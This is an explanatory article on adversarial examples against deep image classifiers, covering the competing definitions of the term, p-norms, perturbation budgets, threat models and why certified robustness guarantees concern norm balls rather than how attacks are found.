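# Adversarial examples against deep classifiers: definition, perturbation budgets, and why certified defences ignore how attacks are found

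## Classifiers, input gradients and distances

In the sense that made the term famous, an adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so slightly that its true class stays the same but a machine-learning model's answer changes. Researchers dispute how much more the term should cover. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they added a faint, computed pattern, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look alike to a person. The pattern moved each colour value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The percentages come from the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the figure.

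The problem is older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites demonstrations against spam filters in 2004. It credits two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, with independently discovering in 2013 how to find adversarial examples efficiently by following gradients. Security is the obvious reason to care, since someone who writes malware would like a detector to pass it as harmless. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, add that random testing is bad at finding rare failures. A system that fails on one input in a billion has less than a 0.1% chance of failing in a million random tests, but a deliberate search may find the failure directly.

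Researchers can assess a classifier's robustness by attacking it and counting the failures, or by trying to prove that no input change below a stated size alters its output. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness and proofs as giving a lower bound. Both methods use the same few mathematical concepts.

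### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of h by w pixels has hw numbers, one brightness per pixel, and a colour picture has 3hw, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1.

Most published results concern three collections of labelled images. *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) contains digits written by Census Bureau employees and high-school students. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton) contains tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of thing, including airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks. The third collection, made for the ImageNet (2012) competition, is much larger. The organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other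 search engines and had people label them by hand. ImageNet photographs vary in size, so a classifier's software resizes them first. TensorFlow's programming tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* resizes them to 224 × 224 pixels.

| Dataset | Image size | Numbers per image | Classes | Training images | Images for testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
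| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | varies; often resized to 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 at that size | 1,000 | 1.2 million | 50,000 |

(The ImageNet figure in the last column counts the validation images. The organisers kept the labels of the real test set to themselves, so papers generally report accuracy on the validation set.)

A classifier is a function that takes the n numbers of an image and returns m numbers, one for each class. In a neural network, this function is a chain of layers. Each layer typically multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces the class scores, also called logits. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive numbers that add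 up to 1. With three classes and scores of 3, 1 and 0, the softmax gives 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. People call the largest of these the network's confidence, but it can be very high on a wrong answer, as in the panda example.

The classifier predicts the label with the highest score. Carlini and Wagner write this as C(x) = argmaxᵢ F(x)ᵢ, where F is the whole network including the softmax, and write C*(x) for the correct label. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the highest-scoring label is the same before and after it, and proofs about a prediction can use the raw scores alone.

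An image can be treated as a point in a space with n dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each label, and the decision boundary is where the top two scores tie. In the three-class example the leading score is ahead by 2, and an attacker who wants a different label has to move the image to a point where that lead is gone. How far the image must move depends heavily on the direction. Random noise seldom moves it far enough, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) report in their lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, but noise of the same size in a computed direction often does.

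### The loss and its gradient

The computed direction comes from the loss, a number that every trained network already has and that measures how badly the network does on one labelled image. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is 0.17 when that probability is 84.4% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

Training consists of adjusting the weights θ, over very many images, so that the average loss falls. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attack is nearly the same optimisation with the roles exchanged: the attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the image so that the loss rises. In symbols, the attacker looks for

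max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y),

where x is the original image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation (the difference between the changed image and the original) and Δ the set of perturbations that the rules permit. Their own illustration is a picture of a pig that becomes an airliner.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input guides the search. It is a list of n numbers, one for each value in the image, and each measures how fast the loss rises as that value increases. If the entry for a pixel is 2, brightening the pixel by 0.001 adds about 0.002 to the loss. If the entry is −2, darkening the pixel by 0.001 has the same effect. Training instead uses the gradient with respect to the weights. The TensorFlow tutorial explains that the model is no longer being trained, so the weights stay constant and only the image can change.

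Backpropagation, the algorithm used in ordinary training, computes every entry of the input gradient in a single backward pass by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the loss through each layer. Estimating the gradient by changing one input value at a time and rerunning the network would take 150,528 extra runs for a 224 × 224 colour image.

Scores matter here because the label alone gives an attacker nothing to follow. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) makes the point with a network whose output is "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the picture shifts those percentages a little, and the gradient shows which changes favour "cat". If the network returns only the word "airplane", a tiny change normally leaves the output exactly as it was. (The cat-like inputs are still there, of course. They are just harder to locate.)

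For small perturbations the effect on the loss is close to a plain sum:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where g is the input gradient. This goes a long way towards explaining how an invisible change can have a large effect. Take a CIFAR-10 image and suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that the entries of g have an average size of 0.1. Moving one value by one step of 1/255 then changes the loss by about 0.0004, which is nothing. Moving all 3,072 values by one step, each in whichever direction raises the loss, adds about 1.2, enough to take the probability of the correct class from 84% to roughly 25%. With random noise the positive and negative terms tend to cancel; Goodfellow and colleagues note that the expected value of the sum is zero. The approximation gets worse further from x, because a network's response bends, and so one look at the gradient doesn't settle what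 the network does at every nearby point.

### Measuring the size of a change

To say that a change is small one needs a way of measuring it, and the field mostly uses norms. For a perturbation δ with entries δ₁ to δₙ, the p-norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Setting p to 1 gives the sum of the absolute changes, and setting it to 2 gives ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows without limit the largest entry swamps the others, so the ℓ∞ norm is simply the largest single change. The ℓ0 "norm" counts the entries that are not zero. (It isn't strictly a norm, since doubling δ leaves the count where it was.)

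The table works out all four for a perturbation of a four-pixel grey image, and for a second perturbation that spreads its change evenly.

| Norm | What it measures | δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | δ = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ0 | number of values changed | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ1 | total change | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.25 |

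The two perturbations are the same size under ℓ2, but the spread-out one is larger under ℓ1 and smaller under ℓ∞. Whether a perturbation counts as small therefore depends on the norm.

The norm also determines the shape of the region that an attacker may search. This region, called the norm ball around x, contains all inputs within a distance ε of x, where ε is the perturbation budget. The ball is round in ℓ2 and a box in ℓ∞, where every value may move up or down by as much as ε, regardless of the others.

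In high dimensions the gap between norms becomes very wide. A perturbation that changes each of n values by ε has an ℓ2 length of √n × ε. For a 224 × 224 colour image and a single step of 1/255, that is about 1.5. This change is invisible, yet it has a greater ℓ2 length than turning one greyscale pixel from black to white, which has a length of exactly 1. Carlini and Wagner used changes of this size to make Inception v3, another ImageNet network, misclassify images, altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

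The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances also disagree on real digits. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compares pairs of MNIST images. One pair, a 4 and a 9, are only 2.83 apart in ℓ2, while a 4 and a copy of itself with random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel are 4.8 apart. In ℓ∞ the noisy copy is closer, at 0.3, than the different digit, at 1.0. Goodfellow therefore prefers ℓ∞ for images, though he adds that the choice depends on the application. Carlini and Wagner don't choose a best distance, because none of these distances matches human perception perfectly.

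Limits on attackers are commonly set in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 norms, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still lists the same three. The ℓ1 norm is less often used as a limit but appears often in the mathematics. Mądry and colleagues show that, for a linear function with weights w, the maximum increase an attacker can cause by changing each input value by up to ε is ε‖w‖₁. The CIFAR-10 calculation above used this formula with the gradient in place of w.

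Papers also measure perturbations on different scales. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.007 for the panda, which is one step in pixel value after GoogLeNet converts pixel values to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same step is about 0.004.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions

A threat model specifies an attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. An attacker with no restrictions could flip bits in the network's weights, or replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon. Attacks using adversarial examples target a trained model at test time, unlike poisoning, which corrupts the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing.

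An attack can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label, C(x′) ≠ C*(x), where x′ is the changed image. A targeted attacker wants a particular label t. Goodfellow's example of a targeted attacker is a person trying to get past a face-recognition lock, who must pass for somebody with access. Targeted attacks are harder, but an attacker can turn a targeted method into an untargeted one by running it once for every wrong class and keeping the result closest to x. This takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet, where Carlini and Wagner saved time by sampling 100 target classes.

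A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute the input gradient exactly. Black-box attackers lack both, but their access to the model varies. Some can send it images and read the scores, from which they can estimate the gradient. Others see only the final label, but even then, according to NIST, recent techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Others attack a surrogate model of their own and rely on what *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) calls transferability, the tendency of images that fool one network to fool another.

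*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, a 2026 paper on software that reads ballots, ran eleven black-box attacks. Square Attack, which needs the model's scores, did the most damage on five of the eight models. Attacks transferred from another model generally did poorly. A defence that looks strong against transferred attacks may therefore be weak against an attacker who can read scores.

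Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume the white-box case. Cryptographers follow the same rule under Kerckhoffs' principle, which treats the method as public and keeps only a small, replaceable key secret. A white-box attacker can also do everything a black-box attacker can, so robustness against the first implies robustness against the second, but not the reverse.

The rules usually set a norm and a budget ε, and the attacker may submit any x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε. They also commonly assume that the attacker can set pixel values directly, without having to print a picture and hold it up to a camera. Other rules could allow small rotations or, for malware, any edit that leaves the program working. Carlini and colleagues hold attackers to whichever rule applies. If a defence is claimed to be robust to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example whose perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm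 below 0.1 may be worth publishing but does not by itself disprove the claim, since such a perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 norm of as much as 5.5.

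## What counts as an adversarial example

A norm and a budget determine which inputs an attacker may submit, but not which of those inputs count as adversarial examples. Goodfellow, who coined the term in a 2013 paper he co-wrote, said five years later that the community had no standard definition and that usage had changed over time. Two definitions are in use. Both cover the panda, but they differ on many other inputs, and only one lets a researcher state precisely and prove that a classifier has no adversarial examples in some region.

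### A small change or an attacker's intent

The original definition is narrow. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) used the term for images that a network had classified correctly until a hardly perceptible change made it err. The new answers count as mistakes because such a small change does not normally alter what an image shows. The definition depends on a particular network's answers, so the same image can be adversarial for one network but not for another.

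The broad definition first appeared in OpenAI's 2017 post, which Goodfellow co-wrote. It defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The attacker need not start from an existing image or keep the changes to it small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), again including Goodfellow, adopted this definition for their analysis of security in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They wrote that what matters is that "an adversary supplied it, not that the example itself is somehow special".

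Goodfellow stresses that, under this definition, the change need not be small or invisible, and there need not be a change at all. Someone who photographs a real object in a confusing setting to fool a classifier has made an adversarial example.

He also insists that a mistake is a departure from correct behaviour, not from human perception. In vision, human labels are often the best available approximation to the right answer, but people also make mistakes and fall for optical illusions. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of prime numbers. Whether a number is prime has an objectively correct answer, but people in a hurry are probably not very good at giving it.

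This mattered to them because they wanted to make adversarial examples for people, which would be impossible by definition if human judgement were the standard. They showed 38 volunteers pictures from pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs, for about 63 milliseconds each. Some pictures carried perturbations computed to fool a group of ten networks, and these perturbations influenced which class the volunteers chose. They were large enough to notice, at 32 steps out of 255, but small enough that a person with unlimited time would still see the original animal. (So human judgement does return as a stand-in for the truth, but it is the judgement of somebody unhurried.)

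Finally, Goodfellow wants the term to cover failed attempts. Researchers report a classifier's error rate on adversarial examples, and if only successes qualified, that rate would always be 100%. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey that sorts attacks by what the attacker knows, also requires intent, in that someone must have "specifically crafted" the input, but it counts only inputs that succeed. It calls an adversarial example "grounded" if the attacker made it from a benign input. That is close to the narrow sense, but without any limit on the size of the change.

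Official usage is also inconsistent. The NIST glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified test sample that induces misclassification or misbehaviour, without requiring the modification to be small or intended to cause the error. Elsewhere the same document describes the modified sample as similar to the original. It also describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than computed perturbations.

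European law follows the broad definition. The European Commission's *Article 15* page, which reproduces the AI Act's rules on robustness, describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A separate paragraph of the article covers errors, faults and inconsistencies that no attacker has caused. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial robustness from natural robustness, which often concerns shifts in the data, as when a road-sign classifier fails in its first snowfall.

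### Three ways to write the narrow definition

Turning the narrow definition into a formula takes more care than one might expect. Let C(x) again be the classifier's label for x and C*(x) the correct label, and let x′ be an input within the permitted distance of x. The formula has to compare C(x′) with something. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three versions in the literature:

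- Prediction change: C(x′) ≠ C(x). The classifier's label differs from the one it gave to the original.
- Corrupted instance: C(x′) ≠ C*(x). The classifier's label differs from the correct label of the original.
- Error region: C(x′) ≠ C*(x′). The classifier's label is wrong for the changed input itself.

The formula of Szegedy and colleagues defines adversarial examples by a change in prediction. Its solution is the smallest perturbation r for which the network gives x + r a chosen label. The formula does not include the correct label, although their description in words mentions correct classification twice.

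The three formulas agree if the classifier labels the original correctly and the perturbation does not change the correct label. The table uses a handwritten 4 to show that case and four cases where one of the two conditions fails.

| Label given to the original 4 | Correct label after the change | Label given after the change | Prediction change? | Corrupted instance? | Error region? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
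| 4 | 4 | 9 | yes | yes | yes |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | no | yes | yes |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | no | no | yes |

Suppose the classifier misreads the original 4 as a 9. If it still predicts "9" after the perturbation, its prediction is wrong but has not changed. If the perturbation corrects the error, the prediction-change formula counts the result as an adversarial example even though the classifier gets it right. In the last two rows, the perturbation actually turns the 4 into a 9, so "9" is correct and "4" is a mistake. Only the error-region formula gives that result.

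The formulas can also give different results for how robust a classifier is. Diochnos and colleagues study a very simple kind of classifier that outputs "yes" only if every input bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the inputs are random bits, the correct rule lists two bits, and the learned rule lists those two and eighteen more. To change the learned rule's output, an attacker normally has to turn every listed 0 into a 1, which takes ten flips on average, so the classifier looks robust by the prediction-change formula.

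Making the classifier wrong is much easier. The attacker only has to set the two bits that matter, which makes the correct answer "yes" while the learned rule almost certainly still gives "no". This takes one flip on average, counting zero flips for the quarter of inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. If an attacker does change the learned rule's answer from "no" to "yes", the new answer is correct, because an input with all twenty bits set also satisfies the correct rule.

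Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend the error-region formula as the default. It also gives the sensible result that a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples. Under the other two formulas, such a classifier can still have poor robustness, because its answer must change wherever the correct answer does.

Nobody has a list of correct labels for perturbed images. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls the error-region definition typically not measurable for this reason and uses the corrupted-instance definition instead. Most of the field does the same. Gilmer and colleagues describe a set of rules, shared by well over fifty papers on defences, that scores the classifier's answer against the label of the starting image. Elsayed and colleagues state the underlying assumption that a small perturbation does not change the true class. They acknowledge that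 this is philosophically difficult, because a perturbed image is probably no longer a photograph of any real scene, so it is hard to say what its true class would be. Diochnos and colleagues accept formulas other than the error-region one as ways of estimating robustness, but not as its definition.

In practice, the narrow definition relies on a convention. Researchers start from an image that the classifier labels correctly, choose a budget that they believe preserves the class, and give every image within the budget the original's label. That belief is more accurate for some budgets than for others.

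### What a claim about all adversarial examples would say

The narrow definition, however it is written, depends only on the original input, the changed input, the classifier and the correct labels. Anyone who has these can check whether the changed input qualifies, and it doesn't matter whether that input came from a gradient method, a lucky guess or a speck of dust on a lens. Diochnos and colleagues state explicitly that their formulas mean only that a suitable x′ exists, and that finding it might be computationally infeasible.

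Under the broad definition, by contrast, whether an input is an adversarial example depends on how it was made. If an attacker's image and a tourist's phone photo were identical in every pixel, only the attacker's image would be an adversarial example.

This difference decides whether one can make a mathematical claim about all adversarial examples. In the narrow sense, the claim that a classifier has none within ε of a correctly classified image x, with label y, is

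for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, C(x′) = y.

A researcher knows what every symbol here stands for. The statement doesn't mention an attacker, and its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone has tried an attack.

The broad counterpart would be that no attacker can design an input that causes a mistake. Nobody can write down the set of inputs this claim covers, because it depends on what people want and what they will think of next. Since a determined attacker might submit anything, the claim could instead require the right answer on every possible input, so that C(x) = C*(x) for all x. But somebody would then have to specify the correct label for every possible arrangement of pixels, most of which look like static.

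Fenaux and Kerschbaum have partly formalised the attacker. They represent each thing an attacker might know, such as the weights, the scores or the training data, as an oracle that the attacker can query. They rank one oracle above another if the first's output is enough to work out the second's. For example, an oracle that returns scores ranks above one that returns only labels, because the label is the class with the highest score. To model stealth, they use a "distinguisher", a function meant to output 1 for adversarial inputs and 0 for benign ones.

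The ranking makes attacks easier to compare, but it concerns how an attacker could find a point, which doesn't affect whether the point exists. The distinguisher has to match human perception, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum concede that there is no well-established mathematical framework for human perception. The substitutes they list include p-norms.

The narrow definition's precision does not make it better for security, because that precision comes from excluding some attacks. For example, Gilmer and colleagues show a spam image that its sender made from scratch to get an advertisement past a filter. The image has no original from which to measure a distance, so a statement about norm balls around ordinary emails does not cover it.

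### Hard cases

The table applies both definitions to six awkward inputs. For the narrow definition, we assume that the original input was correctly classified and that the change must not alter its true class.

| Input | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An odd but unaltered photograph, taken to fool a classifier | no | yes |
| Small random noise that happens to cause an error | yes | only if someone added it to cause one |
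| An unaltered input that the classifier already gets wrong | no | arguably, if an attacker picked it for that reason |
| A change that turns a 4 into a 9, which the classifier labels "9" | no | only as a failed attempt |
| A meaningless image with a confident label | no | yes, if someone made it to fool the classifier |
| A large, visible sticker | depends on the distance and the budget | yes |

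Goodfellow used his phone to photograph an apple in a mesh bag, and a state-of-the-art vision model gave the picture a single tag, "material". When he blurred the picture, the model tagged it "still life photography", so the bag seems to have been the distraction. Goodfellow counts the photograph as an adversarial example because he deliberately looked for a strange setting that would fool the model. If a shopper had taken the same photograph without that aim, the tag would be an ordinary error. The photograph also shows that "correct behaviour" can be hard to define. Goodfellow's own family could tell that the object was fruit but were not sure it was an apple, and "material" is not exactly false of a picture full of netting.

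Random noise gives the opposite result. It seldom causes an error: in one test by Szegedy and colleagues, noise that made digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified. But if a random perturbation within the budget does cause one, the result fits the narrow definition as well as any computed one does. A guarantee for the whole norm ball therefore also covers camera noise, as long as the noise stays inside the ball. (Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so some of it may not.)

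An easy option for an attacker is to submit an unmodified input and hope that the classifier gets it wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Their example is "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture contains a hot dog. Twitter users fooled it with ordinary objects such as a granola bar. Goodfellow adds that an attacker who finds one such misclassified input can submit it repeatedly.

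The formal variants also differ on inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. With a budget of zero, there are no adversarial examples under the prediction-change formula, while the other two give the ordinary error rate. The narrow definition excludes these inputs because the classifier was never right about them, but they still count against robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier classifies correctly throughout the norm ball. A classifier with a clean accuracy of 90% cannot have a robust accuracy above 90%, however stable its predictions are.

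If a change actually turns one digit into another, the main problem is scoring. Attack software compares the new prediction with the original label, so it would count a correct reading of the new digit as a successful attack.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) bred the meaningless images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* by artificial evolution. A program mutated images at random and kept any that scored higher for some class than the best image so far. In fewer than 50 generations, each run produced images that looked nothing like digits but that a network trained on MNIST classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. A network trained on ImageNet was harder to fool. Mutating individual pixels reached 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes, and evolving regular patterns gave a median confidence of about 88%.

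*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* examines "fooling images", which people can't recognise but networks label with high confidence. Its leading explanation is that a discriminative classifier divides up the whole input space, so the region labelled "starfish" can extend far beyond anything that resembles a photograph of a starfish. The paper also tests retraining with an added "fooling images" class. Fifteen rounds of this did not help the MNIST network, but a single round cut the ImageNet network's median confidence on new fooling images to 11.7%.

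Goodfellow and colleagues call such inputs "rubbish class" examples and treat them as a related but separate concept. One of their networks had an error rate of 98.35% on pure Gaussian noise, with an average confidence of 92.8% in its mistakes. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) also distinguishes fooling images from adversarial examples. It loosely defines an adversarial example as an input that a person would put in one class but a network puts in another with a high score.

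An image of static has no correct class and no correctly classified original, so the narrow definition does not apply. The network's answer is not clearly a mistake either, because a classifier with ten outputs, one for each digit, must assign a digit to any input. Low confidence is the only possible indication that none of the digits fits.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made the sticker for *Adversarial Patch*, which studied what an attacker could do without having to hide the change. They placed the printed patch on a table, and a classifier labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. The same patch works in other scenes and anywhere in the camera's view. The change is very large in ℓ∞, since pixels under the sticker can take any value, but it may be modest in ℓ0, because the other pixels stay as they were. Whether the sticker fits the narrow definition therefore depends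 on the distance measure and the budget.

A mathematical guarantee can cover every permitted input even when the changes are visible, as with a sticker, provided that the permitted changes can be defined as a set. *PatchCleanser* (2021), for example, is a certified defence against patches, where the permitted inputs are those that differ from the original only inside a patch of limited size.

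## How large a change the attacker may make

An attacker who may alter only a patch of the image is limited by the patch's size. When the attacker may change every pixel, the limit is a perturbation budget, which consists of a norm and a radius ε. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, for example, the attacker may raise or lower each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats both the norm and the radius as part of any statement about robustness.

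### Smallest change or fixed budget

The robust radius is the size of the smallest change to an image that flips the classifier's label. One can also fix a maximum size ε in advance and ask whether any change within it flips the label. The robust radius answers this question for every ε, whereas the answer for one ε shows only whether the radius is greater than ε.

Carlini and colleagues give a measure of robustness for each question. In the notation used so far, they are

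average over the images of: min ‖x′ − x‖ₚ such that C(x′) ≠ y,

average over the images of: max loss(x′, y) such that ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the second average is the share of images on which an ideal attacker succeeds, which is one minus the robust accuracy.

Robust accuracy at a fixed budget and average robust radius can rank classifiers differently. Suppose classifier A has a robust radius of 0.10 on every image, while classifier B has 0.02 on half of them and 0.18 on the rest, so both average 0.10. At a budget of 0.05, A has a robust accuracy of 100% and B has 50%. At a budget of 0.15, A drops to zero and B still has 50%. Robust accuracy at one budget is therefore a poor guide to robust accuracy at others, and a classifier's average radius can be much larger than its radius on many of the images.

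Robust accuracy can never rise as the budget ε grows, because a larger ball contains every smaller one. Measured robust accuracy sometimes does rise. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacked software that reads marks on ballots, measured a robustness of 0 for one network at ε = 64/255 and 0.453 at ε = 255/255. The network can't have been more robust at the larger budget, so the attack must have searched the larger ball less well.

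An attack must also measure the distance from the original image, which is easy to get wrong in code. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes an attack that reduced a defence's accuracy to nearly zero. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each to 8/255, but it measured that change from the previous round's output. The total change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and could reach 160/255 after twenty. The attack's first author confirmed the mistake. Fort co-wrote the defence, so he had a stake in the matter. He reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% against attacks that stay within the budget, but he measured it on a stronger version of the defence than the one originally attacked.

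### The distance to a straight boundary

For a linear classifier, both questions have exact, one-line answers. Suppose a classifier with three inputs answers "yes" when the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 1.2 is above zero. For the input (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), the score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.0 − 1.2 = 0.6, so the answer is "yes". An attacker must lower the score by 0.6 to reach the boundary.

Suppose a linear classifier has three inputs with weights of magnitude 2, 1 and 2, and an attacker must lower its score by 0.6 to reach the decision boundary. The best way to do this depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change, so the attacker can move all three inputs by the same amount t, each in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by 2t + t + 2t = 5t, so t must be 0.12. Under the ℓ2 norm, the shortest route is perpendicular to the boundary. The weight vector has length √(4 + 1 + 4)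 = 3, so each unit of distance lowers the score by 3, and the attacker needs a distance of 0.6/3 = 0.2. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so the attacker does best to change only one input, chosen from those with the largest weight. Changing it by t lowers the score by 2t, so t must be 0.3.

| Norm that limits the attacker | Norm applied to the weights | Its value | Distance to the boundary | A smallest perturbation |
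| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 2 | 0.3 | (−0.3, 0, 0) |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 3 | 0.2 | (−0.133, 0.067, −0.133) |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 5 | 0.12 | (−0.12, 0.12, −0.12) |

Mathematicians call the norm in the second column the dual of the norm in the first. The dual norm of the weights w is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the score:

‖w‖* = max of w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ over all v with ‖v‖ₚ ≤ 1.

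A perturbation of size t can then change the score by at most t‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of w, and the best perturbation achieves this maximum. The distance to the boundary is therefore the absolute value of the score divided by ‖w‖*. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) derives this formula for any p-norm, whose dual is the q-norm with q = p/(p − 1). So q is 2 when p = 2 and approaches 1 as p goes to infinity, which is why the ℓ1 norm often appears in work on ℓ∞ attacks.

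The dual norm also determines how far an attacker with a fixed budget can lower the score. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker can lower it by at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The score stays at 0.1 or above, so no permitted change flips the answer. With a budget of 0.15, the attacker can lower it by up to 0.75, which is enough to flip the answer.

With more than two classes, the predicted class has a boundary with each of the others, so a ten-class linear classifier has nine to check. *DeepFool* (2015), an attack paper, shows that the smallest ℓ2 perturbation moves the image straight to the nearest one. This may not be the boundary with the second-highest-scoring class. Suppose the predicted class outscores class A by 1 and class B by 2, and its weight vector differs from theirs by vectors of length 2 and 8. Dividing each score gap by the corresponding length gives distances of 0.5 and 0.25, so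 the boundary with class B is nearer even though class B has the lower score.

A deep network's boundary is not straight, so the formula holds only approximately and only near the image. Early attacks still used it, with the network's gradient in place of the weights. The best known of these is the fast gradient sign method.

### Budgets in different norms

A budget in one norm can be stricter than a budget in another for some perturbations and looser for others. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, which gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. A common ℓ2 budget for the same images is 36/255, or about 0.14, about a twelfth of that length. But this ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change a single value by 36/255, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

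Neither ball contains the other, so a guarantee for one carries over only to a much smaller version of the other. A guarantee for the ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 covers an ℓ∞ box of radius (36/255)/√3,072, or about 0.65/255, which is less than the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record (1/255). A guarantee for the ℓ∞ box of radius 8/255 covers an ℓ2 ball of radius 8/255, or about 0.03.

Researchers have tried to put the norms on an equal footing by matching volumes. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) suggests this as a fairer comparison, but concludes that no norm is right for every application. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) arrived at 36/255 this way. It wanted an ℓ2 ball with about the same volume as the ℓ∞ box of 2/255, and used the approximate rule

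ε₂ = √(d/π) × ε∞,

where d is the number of values. Curiously, the rule gives 36/255 only if d is 1,024, which is the number of pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. With all 3,072 colour values it gives about 63/255.

Even correctly matched budgets would not be comparable. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) proves that, if an ℓ2 ball and an ℓ∞ ball have equal volumes, the share of that volume they have in common shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows. On CIFAR-10, for example, a random point in the ℓ∞ box of radius 2/255 is typically about 64/255 from the centre in ℓ2, because most of the box lies towards its corners. The ℓ2 ball of equal volume has a radius of about 54/255, so it misses nearly all of the box. A defence against one of these attackers may therefore have been tested on almost none of the perturbations available to the other.

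### Three reasons for a small budget

The choice of ε depends on why the change is supposed to be small, and researchers have given three different reasons.

Goodfellow and colleagues began with the precision of sensors. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to changes that small. This argument doesn't depend on human perception, but it only supports budgets of up to about one step. They also used a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, which is nearly 64 steps. That budget needed a different justification, namely that each pixel in these images roughly means "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the altered digits easily.

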